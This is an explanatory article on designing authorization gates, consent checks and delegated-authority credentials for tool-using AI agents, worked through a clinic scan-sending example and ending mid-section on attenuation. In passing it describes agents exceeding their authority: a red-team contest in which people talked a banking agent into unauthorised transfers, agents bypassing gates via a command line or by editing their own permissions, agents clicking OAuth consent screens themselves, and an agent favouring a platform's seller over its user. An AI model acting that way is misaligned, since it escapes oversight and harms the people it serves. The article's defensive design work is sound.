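# Consent and authority checks before AI agents act: how they are designed and how they fail

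## What a gate before an action is

An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mail program, a payment service, a patient database or a command line, which the agent uses to send messages, move money, change records and run code. A gate is a check that must return "allow" before such an action takes effect. It can also deny the action or refer it to a person.

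Computer security has needed checks of this kind since people first shared a machine, and much of the vocabulary dates from the 1970s. Agents increase the need because nobody specifies their actions in advance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". A reviewer can read a conventional program's sequence of calls in its code, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that an agent puts the sequence together while it runs. The agent does this from text that mixes instructions with whatever its tools have just returned.

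Suppose Dana, a clinic receptionist, asks an assistant agent to send Mr Okafor's scan to a specialist, Dr Lind. The clinic's rules require the patient's agreement.

### The agent loop

Agents run in a loop. Software around the model sends it Dana's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to read, change, send or run something. The surrounding software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a message for the user and no tool call. Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, that one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

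At the clinic, the model might first search the patient records for "Okafor" and find two scans, one from March and one from last week. It then looks up Dr Lind's address in the address book. Finally, it proposes a call to the mail tool, with that address as the recipient and last week's scan as the attachment. Nothing leaves the clinic until the mail tool runs.

Different software runs on each side of that gap. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, the model only emits the request, and other code carries it out. That code can stop and check the request first. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies this as the right moment to decide whether an action may go ahead. A later check can only report what happened, and an earlier one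 has less information. When Dana types the request, nobody yet knows which of the two scans the model will pick or what address it will find, so approval at that stage would cover many possible actions.

Whoever runs a tool controls the moment before it acts. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the developer usually receives a finished result, so a gate in the developer's program comes too late to stop those tools.

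An instruction to the model is not a gate. The clinic could write "never send scans without the patient's agreement" into the agent's standing instructions. Surapani and colleagues grant that training makes models less likely to propose forbidden actions, but they object that a model complies only with some probability and that its compliance leaves no record of a decision.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public contest in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. Uchibeke's company, which develops a gate for agents, ran the contest. When the gate had a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. The model declined to propose a transfer in about a quarter of the attempts, and the gate let through nearly everything else. Under a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded. That result is less impressive than it looks,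 because the paper describes the restrictive policy as one with no capabilities and a limit of zero dollars, which would block legitimate payments too. Still, participants persuaded the model in a number of sessions, and their arguments had no effect on the gate.

### Who is asking, and may this happen?

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether the requested act may happen. The distinction was already standard in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request and authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority someone is using or checking. Dana, the clinic and the agent are all principals.

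Suppose Dana has logged in with a password and the agent holds a valid credential for the clinic's mail system. This authenticates both of them but doesn't settle whether the scan may be sent. Authentication fails if a thief uses Dana's password. If the real Dana sends the wrong patient's scan, the failure is one of authorization, which a stronger password would not have prevented. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about agents, which may hold a valid access token and still lack authority for a particular request.

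None of this is unique to AI. In a post on agent identity, NIST says many of the current problems are the same ones identity systems have had for decades, and it urges developers to build on existing standards.

Authorization has two working parts, one that decides and one that enforces. Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin (2000), in *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control*, called them the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. Their subject was routers and the reservation of network capacity, but the exchange they described carries over to agents almost unchanged:

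1. The enforcement point receives a request that needs a decision, and sends the details to the decision point.
2. The decision point applies the rules, looking things up elsewhere if necessary, and returns an answer.
3. The enforcement point accepts or blocks the request accordingly. It has no power to overrule the answer.

Yavatkar and colleagues added that the enforcement point must consult the decision point even when a request carries no policy information, because otherwise a requester could avoid the rules by leaving that information out. They also let the decision point change an earlier decision at any time and notify the enforcement point, which matters when a patient can change his mind.

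In the clinic, the enforcement point could be a few lines of code wrapped around the mail tool. The decision point could be a service that holds the clinic's rules and can look up what Mr Okafor has signed. The two parts fail in different ways. If the rules are wrong, the code around the mail tool will reliably send scans that should have stayed in the clinic. If the agent also has a command line that can transfer files, it can bypass even correct rules, because the decision service will receive no request about the transfer.

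### Requirements from the 1970s

Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Keeping outsiders off the machine would not help, because the threat was a malicious user who was allowed to log in. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is a matrix with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

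Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without that analysis and testing, nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements.

The study applied these requirements to the HIS 635, a computer of the time, and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware acted as a reference monitor only part of the time. It confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, but programs had to call on the operating system for jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the confinement suspended. If the operating system itself is treated as the monitor, then the monitor ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to test exhaustively.

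The same test applies to a gate for an agent. If the agent can edit the file that holds its own permissions, the gate is not tamper-proof. If some tools bypass it, it is not always invoked. A gate that consists of a second language model fails the third requirement, because nobody knows how to test a language model completely. Such a gate can still be useful, but its reliability has to be judged by measured error rates, which give weaker assurance than Anderson wanted. According to the study, the reference monitor also depends on positive identification of every user at all times, physical security, and protected communications. If a gate misidentifies the user, it can wrongly allow or refuse an action even when its rules are correct.

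Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles recur constantly in writing about agents. One is complete mediation, which requires checking authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of shortcuts that remember the result of an earlier check, because authority can change while the remembered result stays the same. If Mr Okafor agrees on Monday and withdraws on Wednesday, a gate that reuses Monday's answer on Thursday will still let the scan through. Zhou and Zhang describe a further complication specific to agents. A single action can set off effects in other tools, other agents and outside services, and a check on the first call may cover none of them.

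Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. This limits the harm from accidents and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. But an agent's job doesn't require one fixed set of privileges because, as Zhou and Zhang observe, different plans for the same goal need different permissions. Suppose Dr Lind needs the scan in another file format. The agent could convert it on the clinic's own computer or upload it to a conversion service on the web. Both plans complete the task, but the second also discloses the scan to a company that nobody mentioned to Mr Okafor, so completing the task isn't evidence that the agent stayed within its authority.

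Under the third principle, fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a listed condition permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If the clinic keeps a list of approved recipients and forgets Dr Lind, the gate blocks the scan, Dr Lind's office telephones, and someone fixes the list. If the clinic instead keeps a list of forbidden recipients and leaves one out, the scan goes out, the system appears to work normally, and quite possibly nobody ever finds out.

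Failing closed applies the same idea to breakdowns. If the gate cannot reach a decision, the action does not happen. Uchibeke's specification shows what this involves in practice. It treats authorization as a function,

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

where T is the tool call, P a signed credential that lists what the agent may do, Π the policy for that kind of action, D the decision (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and L a log entry. The function denies the call if the credential is inactive, if the tool is not among the listed capabilities, if no policy exists for it, or if the credential's level of verification is too low. Only then does it go through the policy's own rules, such as a maximum amount, and any rule that the call breaks produces a denial. A call that survives all this goes to a person if the credential demands approval, and otherwise proceeds. (The reference software did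 not yet implement the step that refers a call to a person.) In the banking contest 173 denials came from malformed or incomplete requests that the gate could not evaluate.

A gate that fails closed blocks legitimate actions when its decision service is down. A clinic that loses the service on a Friday evening cannot send an urgent scan, and somebody will want a switch that lets everything through. Uchibeke's specification allows operators to configure such a switch for development and migration, with its use recorded in the log. Saltzer and Schroeder presented their principles as warnings, and accepted that a designer might depart from one after carefully considering the consequences.

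### Sandboxes and monitoring

A sandbox is an enclosure that restricts which files, network addresses and processes a program can reach. It limits damage, and people sometimes mistake it for a gate. Uchibeke illustrates the difference with an agent that has a limit of $100 per transaction and asks a payment service to charge $500. The sandbox permits traffic to the payment service, so the charge goes through. A gate compares the amount with the limit and refuses. At the clinic, a sandbox could confine the agent to the image archive and the mail server, but a scan addressed to the wrong Dr Lind would still go out through that mail server.

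A sandbox is still useful after a gate has allowed an action. The gate may let an agent run a program with harmful side effects that nobody foresaw, and Uchibeke concedes that the proposed scheme does not defend against these. A sandbox can at least contain them if it covers the tool the agent is using. Bolin reports that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

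Monitoring records what an agent did and alerts someone if it looks wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed an early version called "compromise recording", and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief will get in but the owner will see the damage. This can be enough when the owner has a remedy. An army that knows the enemy has read its plan can draw up another, but a new scan would not make Mr Okafor's leaked one worthless. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought the approach suited computers poorly, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage and a clever intruder can alter the records.

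The guide from NIST, NSA and CISA lists technical controls under preparation, monitoring under detection, and shutting down an agent under response. An organisation needs all three, partly because it often learns from logs that a gate's rules were wrong.

### Three questions about one scan

Suppose the clinic has built its gate well. The mail tool cannot run without a response from the decision service, a missing response counts as a refusal, and the agent has no other way to send files. The clinic still has to decide what the service should check, and Dana's request raises three separate questions.

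- Did Mr Okafor agree to this? This is a matter of consent, which comes from the person whose interest the act affects.
- Did Dana hand over this task? This concerns delegated authority, the power to act that one principal passes to another.
- May someone in Dana's post release scans? This calls for a role check, and the answer depends on the clinic's rules about receptionists, whoever holds the job.

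The evidence for each is in a different place: a form or note in the patient's file, the words Dana typed, and the clinic's staff rules. The agent's access to the image archive doesn't settle any of them since, as Zhou and Zhang stress, permission to read a document need not include authority to transmit it. A box on Dana's screen that reads "Send this scan?" may confirm that Dana wants the scan sent, but Dana can click yes in good faith without knowing whether anyone has asked Mr Okafor.

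## Consent: agreement from the person affected

Mr Okafor has a right to have the clinic keep his scan private. If he agrees to let the clinic send it to Dr Lind, he gives up that right for this one disclosure, and the clinic does not wrong him by sending it. Most of the careful work on consent comes from moral philosophy, medical ethics and data protection law.

### Waiving a right

Someone asks to borrow a friend's car, and the friend says yes. Before that, the borrower had a duty not to take the car. By consenting, the friend waives the right behind that duty, so the duty lapses for the length of the loan. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, uses this case and reports that philosophers agree on this much. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, define valid consent in these terms: a person's act is valid consent to something if and only if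 the person thereby waives a right against it.

Waivers are usually narrow. Millum and Bromwich point out that a patient who lets a doctor draw blood has not let anyone else put a needle in the same arm, or let the doctor hug him. Mr Okafor's agreement likewise covers a particular scan, sender and recipient. If he agreed to have last week's scan sent and the agent attaches the one from March, he hasn't consented to that disclosure.

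Philosophers disagree about whether consent happens in the mind or in behaviour. On one view, Mr Okafor consents as soon as he inwardly waives his right, and telling the clinic only reports that consent. On another, he consents only when he communicates his agreement or tries to. Renzo takes an intermediate position, arguing that if Mr Okafor was privately content but the clinic sent the scan without finding out, his consent counts for something but is defective, and the clinic may still owe him an apology or an explanation. The dispute makes little difference to a gate, which can't detect private agreement and so has no grounds for releasing the scan unless Mr Okafor has expressed his agreement somehow.

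### Authorising and going along

Faden and Beauchamp (1986) give an influential account of informed consent in medical ethics in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*. On their account, patients give informed consent when they intentionally authorise a professional to do something, and do so with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. To authorise is to use one's own right or power to give someone else the right to act, and to take on some responsibility for what follows. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal does not authorise it, and a patient who signs because the doctor said so may only be submitting too. Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, though they allow that the idea could extend to appliance repairs or bank withdrawals.

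Dana's request to the agent is an instruction. An instruction directs someone to act, whereas consent removes an obstacle to acting without requiring anyone to act. One request can do both, as when Mr Okafor tells his own assistant to send his own copy of the scan and so consents to the disclosure. Dana's request can't also give consent, because the privacy at stake isn't Dana's.

The reviewer who approves an agent's action need not be the person affected by it. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or expands what the agent may do. A radiologist who confirms that the agent picked the right scan has made a valuable check but has not waived anything on the patient's behalf.

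Institutions can't observe understanding or intention directly, so they rely on rules about forms, witnesses, waiting periods and minimum ages. Some health professionals say "consenting the patient" to mean getting a signature. Faden and Beauchamp call consent that satisfies the rules "effective consent". They distinguish it from real authorisation and show that either can exist without the other. In their example, 19-year-old Carol talks to the surgeons and her friends and decides to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where nobody under 21 can legally consent to surgery. She authorises the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Under a North Carolina statute, by contrast, a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient didn't.

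A gate can only check effective consent. Faden and Beauchamp's way of comparing sets of consent rules also applies to gates. Other things being equal, the better rules produce more genuine authorisations, reject fewer of them, and accept fewer signatures from people who didn't authorise anything. Faden and Beauchamp accept that the burden on staff and the effect on patients' welfare also count, and these often differ between sets of rules.

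### The tests in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, contains the best-known set of such rules. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". The data subject is the person the data describe. The European Data Protection Board (2020), in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*, explains what the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must do to meet each part of this definition.

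Consent is freely given only if the person can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. A photo-editing app fails this test if it requires users to share their location for advertising, because it doesn't need their location to edit photos. The Board also doubts that employees can usually consent freely to their employer's use of their data, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. It allows exceptions, such as when a film crew records in an office and anyone who would rather not appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere.

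Consent is specific when it is given for a particular purpose. If a cable company has consent to use viewing habits for film suggestions, it needs new consent before it lets other companies use them for targeted advertising. Consent is informed when people know at least who the controller is, what each use is for, what type of data it involves and that they can withdraw. In some cases they must also be told about automated decisions or the risks of sending data abroad. Consent must also be unambiguous, which requires a statement or a clear affirmative action, so a box that the controller ticked in advance does not count.

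Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016) requires the controller to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. If a request for consent appears in a document that also covers other matters, it must be clearly distinguishable from them. People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

Health data can require explicit consent. In a European Data Protection Board example that closely resembles Mr Okafor's case, a cosmetic surgery clinic wants to send a patient's record to an outside expert for a second opinion and asks the patient for an electronic signature.

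Consent is one of six lawful bases for using personal data under the GDPR. If an organisation needs the data to perform a contract, for instance, the European Data Protection Board says consent is the wrong basis. A designer should find out which basis applies before adding a consent prompt, because the prompt misleads people if the organisation will use their data whatever they answer.

### From a click to a permission

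Most approval prompts rely on an inference that nobody writes down:

1. The user clicked "approve".
2. So the user understood the act.
3. So the user agreed to it.
4. The user was entitled to agree.
5. So the act is permissible.

The click itself is the most reliable part. The European Data Protection Board would accept a swipe, or even turning a phone in a figure of eight, if people know what the gesture means. It rejects scrolling because scrolling is hard to distinguish from ordinary use of a page. Clicks can also be ambiguous, since people click to dismiss a box. And a log entry identifies an account, so at a shared reception desk a colleague may have clicked. Requiring a distinct gesture and a fresh login solves most of these problems.

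A click doesn't prove that the person read the prompt, let alone understood it. The Board describes "click fatigue", in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them. How often this happens with agents would have to be measured.

One reply is that valid consent needs less understanding than people assume. Nobody knows everything about an experimental vaccine, yet volunteers can consent to receive one. Millum and Bromwich require people to understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. For the last requirement, both parties must share an understanding of which rights will change, but they needn't picture the same thing. If Freya texts Massimo that she is waiting outside in her car, she has told him where she is even if he imagines a red Corvette and then finds a white Mini. In their hard case, a patient named Vincent agrees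 to "a needle" while imagining the kind used for blood tests. The doctor means the much wider needle used for a muscle biopsy, which Vincent would have refused. Millum and Bromwich propose asking whether the conversation, in its context, conveyed the same kind of needle to both of them.

Another reply is that a fair chance to understand is enough. Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, challenge the view that valid consent has to be an autonomous authorisation. Bromwich and Millum (2013) likewise hold that consent can be valid even when the person hasn't understood everything the other side ought to disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the example of a patient who fails to understand a simple explanation through her own neglect, where it is hard to blame her doctor.

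These replies are good when the prompt is clear and the user ignored it. They don't defend a prompt that reads "Allow mail tool?" and omits the attachment and the recipient, because its reader never had the chance to understand. The prompt should include the details that define the waiver, which for Mr Okafor are the scan, the recipient and the reason. Printing every detail could make the prompt harder to understand, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a form can become so long that it hinders comprehension.

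People can also understand an act perfectly and approve it without agreeing to it, because refusing would end the task or because the request seems to come from the boss. But having few options doesn't always invalidate consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a sick person whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death, and concludes that she can surely still consent to take it. Some philosophers infer that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly removes options. European law reaches a similar result through a test of whether the service needs what it requests. An agent that can't send a letter without an address may fairly insist on one, but not on the user's whole contact list.

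Dana's click fails completely on entitlement, because Dana has no power to waive Mr Okafor's right, even after reading every word and agreeing wholeheartedly. People do often agree for others, but something besides a click gives them the power to do so. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, lists roles, contracts, legal instruments and relationships, such as a parent's with a child, as sources of authority. In medicine, proxies decide for patients who can't. Dana could properly click to report that Mr Okafor has signed a form, and a gate could then check for the form.

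Even valid consent from the right person may not make an act permissible. On the accounts that Hurd (2024) describes as liberty-enhancing in *The Normative Force of Consent*, an act no longer wrongs the person who consented to it, but it may be wrong for other reasons. Even with the owner's permission, Renzo's traveller may still be wrong to take the car if the trip is trivial and the owner's family needs the car. The European Data Protection Board similarly holds that consent does not legitimise collecting personal data that the purpose doesn't require. An approval prompt can leave such objections to the gate's other checks, provided that those checks exist and the gate isn't configured to treat approval as sufficient.

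### Hard cases

An employee's agent proposes to upload a customer's purchase history to an outside marketing company, and the employee clicks "approve". The data describe the customer, so the employee can't consent to the upload. The customer's agreement to receive the company's own marketing emails doesn't cover it either. In a similar example, the European Data Protection Board requires a retailer to get separate consent, naming each recipient, before it shares customers' details with other companies. A gate should check the customer's record for that consent. The employee's approval can still confirm that the agent chose the right file.

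A box marked "don't ask again" turns a single agreement into standing consent, which is agreement in advance to a class of acts. Faden and Beauchamp accept that people can authorise broadly, and that a patient could even leave all treatment decisions to a doctor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually disapprove of giving a doctor such unlimited authority, but a waiver is easier to accept if it lasts only until the patient asks for control back. People who give standing consent therefore need to be able to find a way to withdraw it.

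Consent also needs boundaries. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, argues that the range of acts a person permits depends on evidence about how to interpret the consent. For a tick box, that evidence would presumably include the wording and the action shown when the person ticked it, but not a definition hidden in the developer's code. If Mr Okafor ticks the box under a request to send one scan to Dr Lind, a fair reading might cover further scans for the same referral, but it would hardly cover his blood tests or a different doctor.

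Some agents go ahead if nobody answers a prompt before a timer expires. Under the GDPR, silence and inactivity don't count as consent. Silence can express agreement where a convention gives it that meaning, as when a nurse approaches with a syringe and the patient doesn't object, and this is the best defence of the timer. But the patient is awake and can see the syringe, while the timer runs out even if the user is at lunch. Users can create their own convention by telling an agent to send their meeting invitations unless they object within ten minutes. They consent when they give that instruction, and their consent covers only what they have the power to permit.

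Doctors who treat unconscious patients sometimes justify it by saying the patient would have agreed. Several writers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy call this "presumed consent" a fiction. Even if it is defensible in an emergency, it is a poor model for routine prompts, where the agent could wait for an answer.

Consent given last month can still be valid. The European Data Protection Board says that asking once can be enough in principle, but that a new purpose requires new consent. So the age of a consent matters less than what has changed since. If Mr Okafor agreed in March that Dr Lind could see the March scan for a second opinion, that agreement doesn't cover last week's scan, or using the March scan for teaching. To apply this, the clinic needs a record of when and how he agreed and what staff told him at the time, not just a field that reads "consent: yes".

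Mr Okafor might also telephone to withdraw his agreement after the agent has converted the file and queued the email. The conversion remains legitimate, but the clinic no longer has his permission to send the email. How much the clinic can still prevent depends on how far the work has gone. Zhou and Zhang note that cutting off access stops future reads, that stopping a request already submitted requires the cooperation of the service carrying it out, and that nobody can recall information from a recipient who has it. Bucci and Lu add that a withdrawal can arrive just as the agent acts, so they want organisations to decide beforehand whether an action in progress may finish. Mr Okafor should know before he agrees that withdrawing will do little for him once Dr Lind has opened the attachment.

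### OAuth consent screens

OAuth is a standard that lets one service use a person's account at another without learning the password. If Mr Okafor wants a scheduling service to see his calendar, the service sends his browser to the calendar provider with its identifier and a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. The provider asks him to log in, then shows a page that names the service and describes the scopes in plain words, such as "See your calendar". If he presses "Allow", the provider returns a short-lived code, which the service exchanges for an access token and attaches that token to its requests. The service may also receive a second token that lets it renew its access when Mr Okafor is not present.

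The process typically leaves a record that an account granted a service certain scopes at a certain time. Granting scopes is better than handing over a password, because it limits the service to those scopes and the provider can cancel the access later. But the record has large gaps as evidence of consent. Scopes usually describe kinds of access, so the record may not include the purpose, the particular appointment or any limit on what the service does with the calendar after reading it. It can't establish that Mr Okafor read the page, or that he could have refused and still booked. It also doesn't include agreement from the other people named in his calendar.

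Zhou and Zhang observe that emerging standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another, including one built on OAuth, also use coarse scopes. In their example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system may issue a credential that records only a general permission to send mail. The mail service then validates the credential correctly and has no basis for refusing a message to Bob. Bucci and Lu likewise find that credentials in general can express permission for a class of actions without its conditions or purposes.

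An agent with a browser can press "Allow" itself. If Mr Okafor asks his assistant to book an appointment and it accepts the scheduling service's request to share his calendar, the provider's record may look the same as if he had pressed the button. But he hasn't read the page, and asking for an appointment isn't obviously agreeing to share a calendar. The agent's acceptance is easiest to defend if he told it in advance which requests to accept. The European Data Protection Board considers a comparable arrangement, consent to websites through browser settings, and says the settings should separate the purposes and name the controllers. An instruction to share his calendar with this scheduling service for booking appointments could meet that standard, but "accept whatever you need to" could not. When the agent reaches a service he has never heard of, it should stop and show him the page.

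## Delegated authority: acting with power someone else has granted

Dana can't waive Mr Okafor's right, but Dana can give the agent a job, just as the clinic gives jobs to Dana. In each case, one principal grants another the power to do certain things, to certain objects, for a certain time. Courts have dealt with disputes about such grants for centuries, mostly after one person sent another to buy, sell or sign for them, and the resulting rules make up the law of agency.

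Agency law calls a person sent to act for someone else an "agent", but this section uses "representative" to avoid confusion with the software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the standard summary of the US rules. Under its definition, agency begins when one person, the principal, shows that they want a representative to act on their behalf and under their control, and the representative agrees.

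### Actual authority, express and implied

Representatives have actual authority for an act if, when they act, they reasonably believe from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants it done. Wishes that the principal kept private don't expand or limit this authority.

Authority is express when the principal's instructions cover the act, and implied when the act is "necessary or incidental" to what the principal asked for. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, someone who agrees to drive a package across the country has implied authority to buy petrol on the principal's behalf. The text also describes a lawyer, engaged for tax and estate planning, who signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. A court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. An AI agent that fills in web forms could easily make the same mistake and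 accept terms it has no authority to accept.

Implied authority lets a representative use judgement within the limits the principal has set. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for at most $100. The representative may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if there is reason to doubt the post. A representative who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and owes the principal the extra $50.

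A Kentucky case shows how a court decides what a vague instruction included. In 1986 the elders of a church hired Bill Hogan to paint its interior. They had decided among themselves that Gary Petty would help if necessary, but nobody told Hogan he had to use Petty, and one elder mentioned that Petty was hard to reach. When Hogan got to the baptistry, which was high and awkward to paint, he hired his brother Sam, who fell off a ladder and broke his arm. Sam could claim compensation as the church's employee only if Bill had authority to hire him. Howard (1990), in *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan*, ruled that Bill did, because the church had let him hire his brother before, one person could not paint the whole interior, and the elders had never told him about their new plan. Howard counted similar past practice among the most important factors.

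A clinic makes the same mistake as the elders if it decides at a staff meeting to stop emailing scans but doesn't update the agent's instructions.

### Apparent authority, subagents and ratification

Someone has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes they can act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal did. Riedl and Desai explain that if a company gives someone the title of vice president and a business card, a supplier may be able to hold the company to a large contract that it never authorised the vice president to sign. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the clinic dismisses Dana on Friday and tells nobody, a supplier who accepts Dana's order on Monday may still have a claim against the clinic.

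This rule protects the outsider, but representatives still have a duty to stay within their actual authority, so a gate should check actual authority. Dr Lind's office may reasonably assume that an email from the clinic's address is authorised, but the clinic's gate should not release the email on that basis.

Under the Restatement, representatives may pass work on to a subagent only if they have actual or apparent authority to do so, and they are responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. An AI agent that hands part of a job to another agent raises the same question about permission, but it can't be held responsible for the result, so a person or an organisation has to be.

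A principal can also accept an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that this binds the principal as if the representative had held actual authority at the time. If the agent orders toner without permission and Dana's manager decides to keep it, the order binds the clinic. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a conscious decision to approve, with full knowledge of the relevant events. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports a case about an unlawful text-message advertisement, in which the court held that the defendants could not ratify the sender's act because the sender was not their agent.

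A gate can't rely on ratification, because it must decide before the agent acts. But what users accept afterwards may affect the agent's authority next time. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that implied authority might arise where a user has repeatedly let an agent perform a category of tasks without intervening. That inference depends on the user knowing what the agent did, so if Dana never opens the log, a hundred unchallenged orders are weak evidence that Dana wanted them.

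### Does agency law apply to AI agents?

Agency law probably does not apply directly to AI agents, at least in the United States. Kolt (2026) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law. The Restatement classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, though it adds the words "at present". Some scholars want courts to treat a computer like a human representative when people use it in the same way, and others think this would only complicate matters. Kolt uses concepts from agency law to describe the problems, without arguing that courts should apply that law to software.

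One objection to applying agency law to AI agents is that a company might try to escape liability by arguing that its agent exceeded its instructions, since principals generally aren't bound by acts outside a representative's actual or apparent authority. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, therefore considers agency law unhelpful in the hardest cases, because it presumes that the AI system itself bears some responsibility. Legislators can close this gap, and a California statute seems to reject the idea that an AI system's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026).

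Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that an AI agent's developer keeps influencing what it does while it supposedly acts for the user, and that agency law has no adequate place for such a party. Lee wants to adapt the law rather than abandon it. Riedl and Desai give an example of the conflict that can result. A user asks an agent to buy an item for under $500. One seller offers it for $425, but the agent buys it from another for $450 because the platform has a deal with that seller. A gate that checks only the user's limit will allow the purchase, but a human representative who made it would have broken a duty of loyalty.

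The law also relies on penalties that have no effect on software. Human representatives know they may have to pay the extra $50. Desai (2026) replies that software engineering can address several of these concerns in other ways, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines people. A payment service that refuses payments over $100 prevents the overspending, whereas the law only decides who pays for it. The service can enforce this limit because someone wrote it down as a number, but most of what a principal implies is never written down.

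### How software represents a grant

If Dana simply shares a password, the image archive can't distinguish the agent from Dana, and its log attributes everything to Dana.

An on-behalf-of credential identifies both. The usual way to get one is OAuth Token Exchange, a 2020 internet standard also known as RFC 8693. At the clinic it could work like this:

1. The agent's software sends the clinic's authorization server a token that represents Dana, a second token that represents the agent, and the name of the service it wants to use.
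2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Dana.
3. If so, it issues a new token with Dana as the subject and the agent in a field called "act", short for actor. The server can give this token a narrower scope and a shorter life than Dana's own.
4. The agent presents the new token to the image archive, which can apply rules about both of them and record both in its log.

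If the agent passes the job to a second agent, another token exchange can put the second agent in the "act" field and nest the first one inside it. But the standard requires services to base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information. The nesting records the chain of actors but doesn't limit what the last agent may do. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci similarly criticizes token exchange for recording who acts for whom without governing whether each step stays within the intent of the original grant.

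*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes building on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the related standard for logging in. The design uses three credentials: one identifies the user, another identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do for that user. A service that receives all three can check who is behind the agent before accepting a request. The paper also proposes using software to translate a user's plain-language instructions into access rules that people can inspect. It presents a design rather than an experiment, and the translation is the most delicate part because an overly broad rule would bring back the problem of coarse scopes.

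Capability tokens take another approach. A capability, in this sense, is a transferable permission: whoever validly holds it may use it, and can pass on a narrower version without asking the issuer. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, show how a token can permit narrowing while preventing widening. They rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The image archive starts with a secret key K and computes

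s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only Mr Okafor's scans")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only until 5 p.m.")

An agent that holds s₁ can add the time limit by computing s₂, then pass on s₂ with the text of both restrictions. The recipient can add a third restriction in the same way. Removing the time limit would require s₁, which the recipient doesn't have and can't recover from s₂. The archive has K, so it repeats the whole calculation, compares the result with the code it received, and checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

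UCAN and ZCAP, which Bucci describes as leading candidates for delegation in chains, achieve the same narrowing with digital signatures. The holder signs the request together with the grant, so a verifier can see which permission the holder used for which request. Bucci recounts a deployment that signed the two separately, which allowed an adversary to attach a different request to valid permissions. Using a single signature over both fixed the fault.

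### Attenuation along a chain

Attenuation is the rule that authority can stay the same or shrink as it passes from one principal to the next, but never grow. If A₀ is the set of things the user may do, and A₁ to Aₖ are the sets that belong to each agent in turn, the authority at the end of the chain is

A(chain) = A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ

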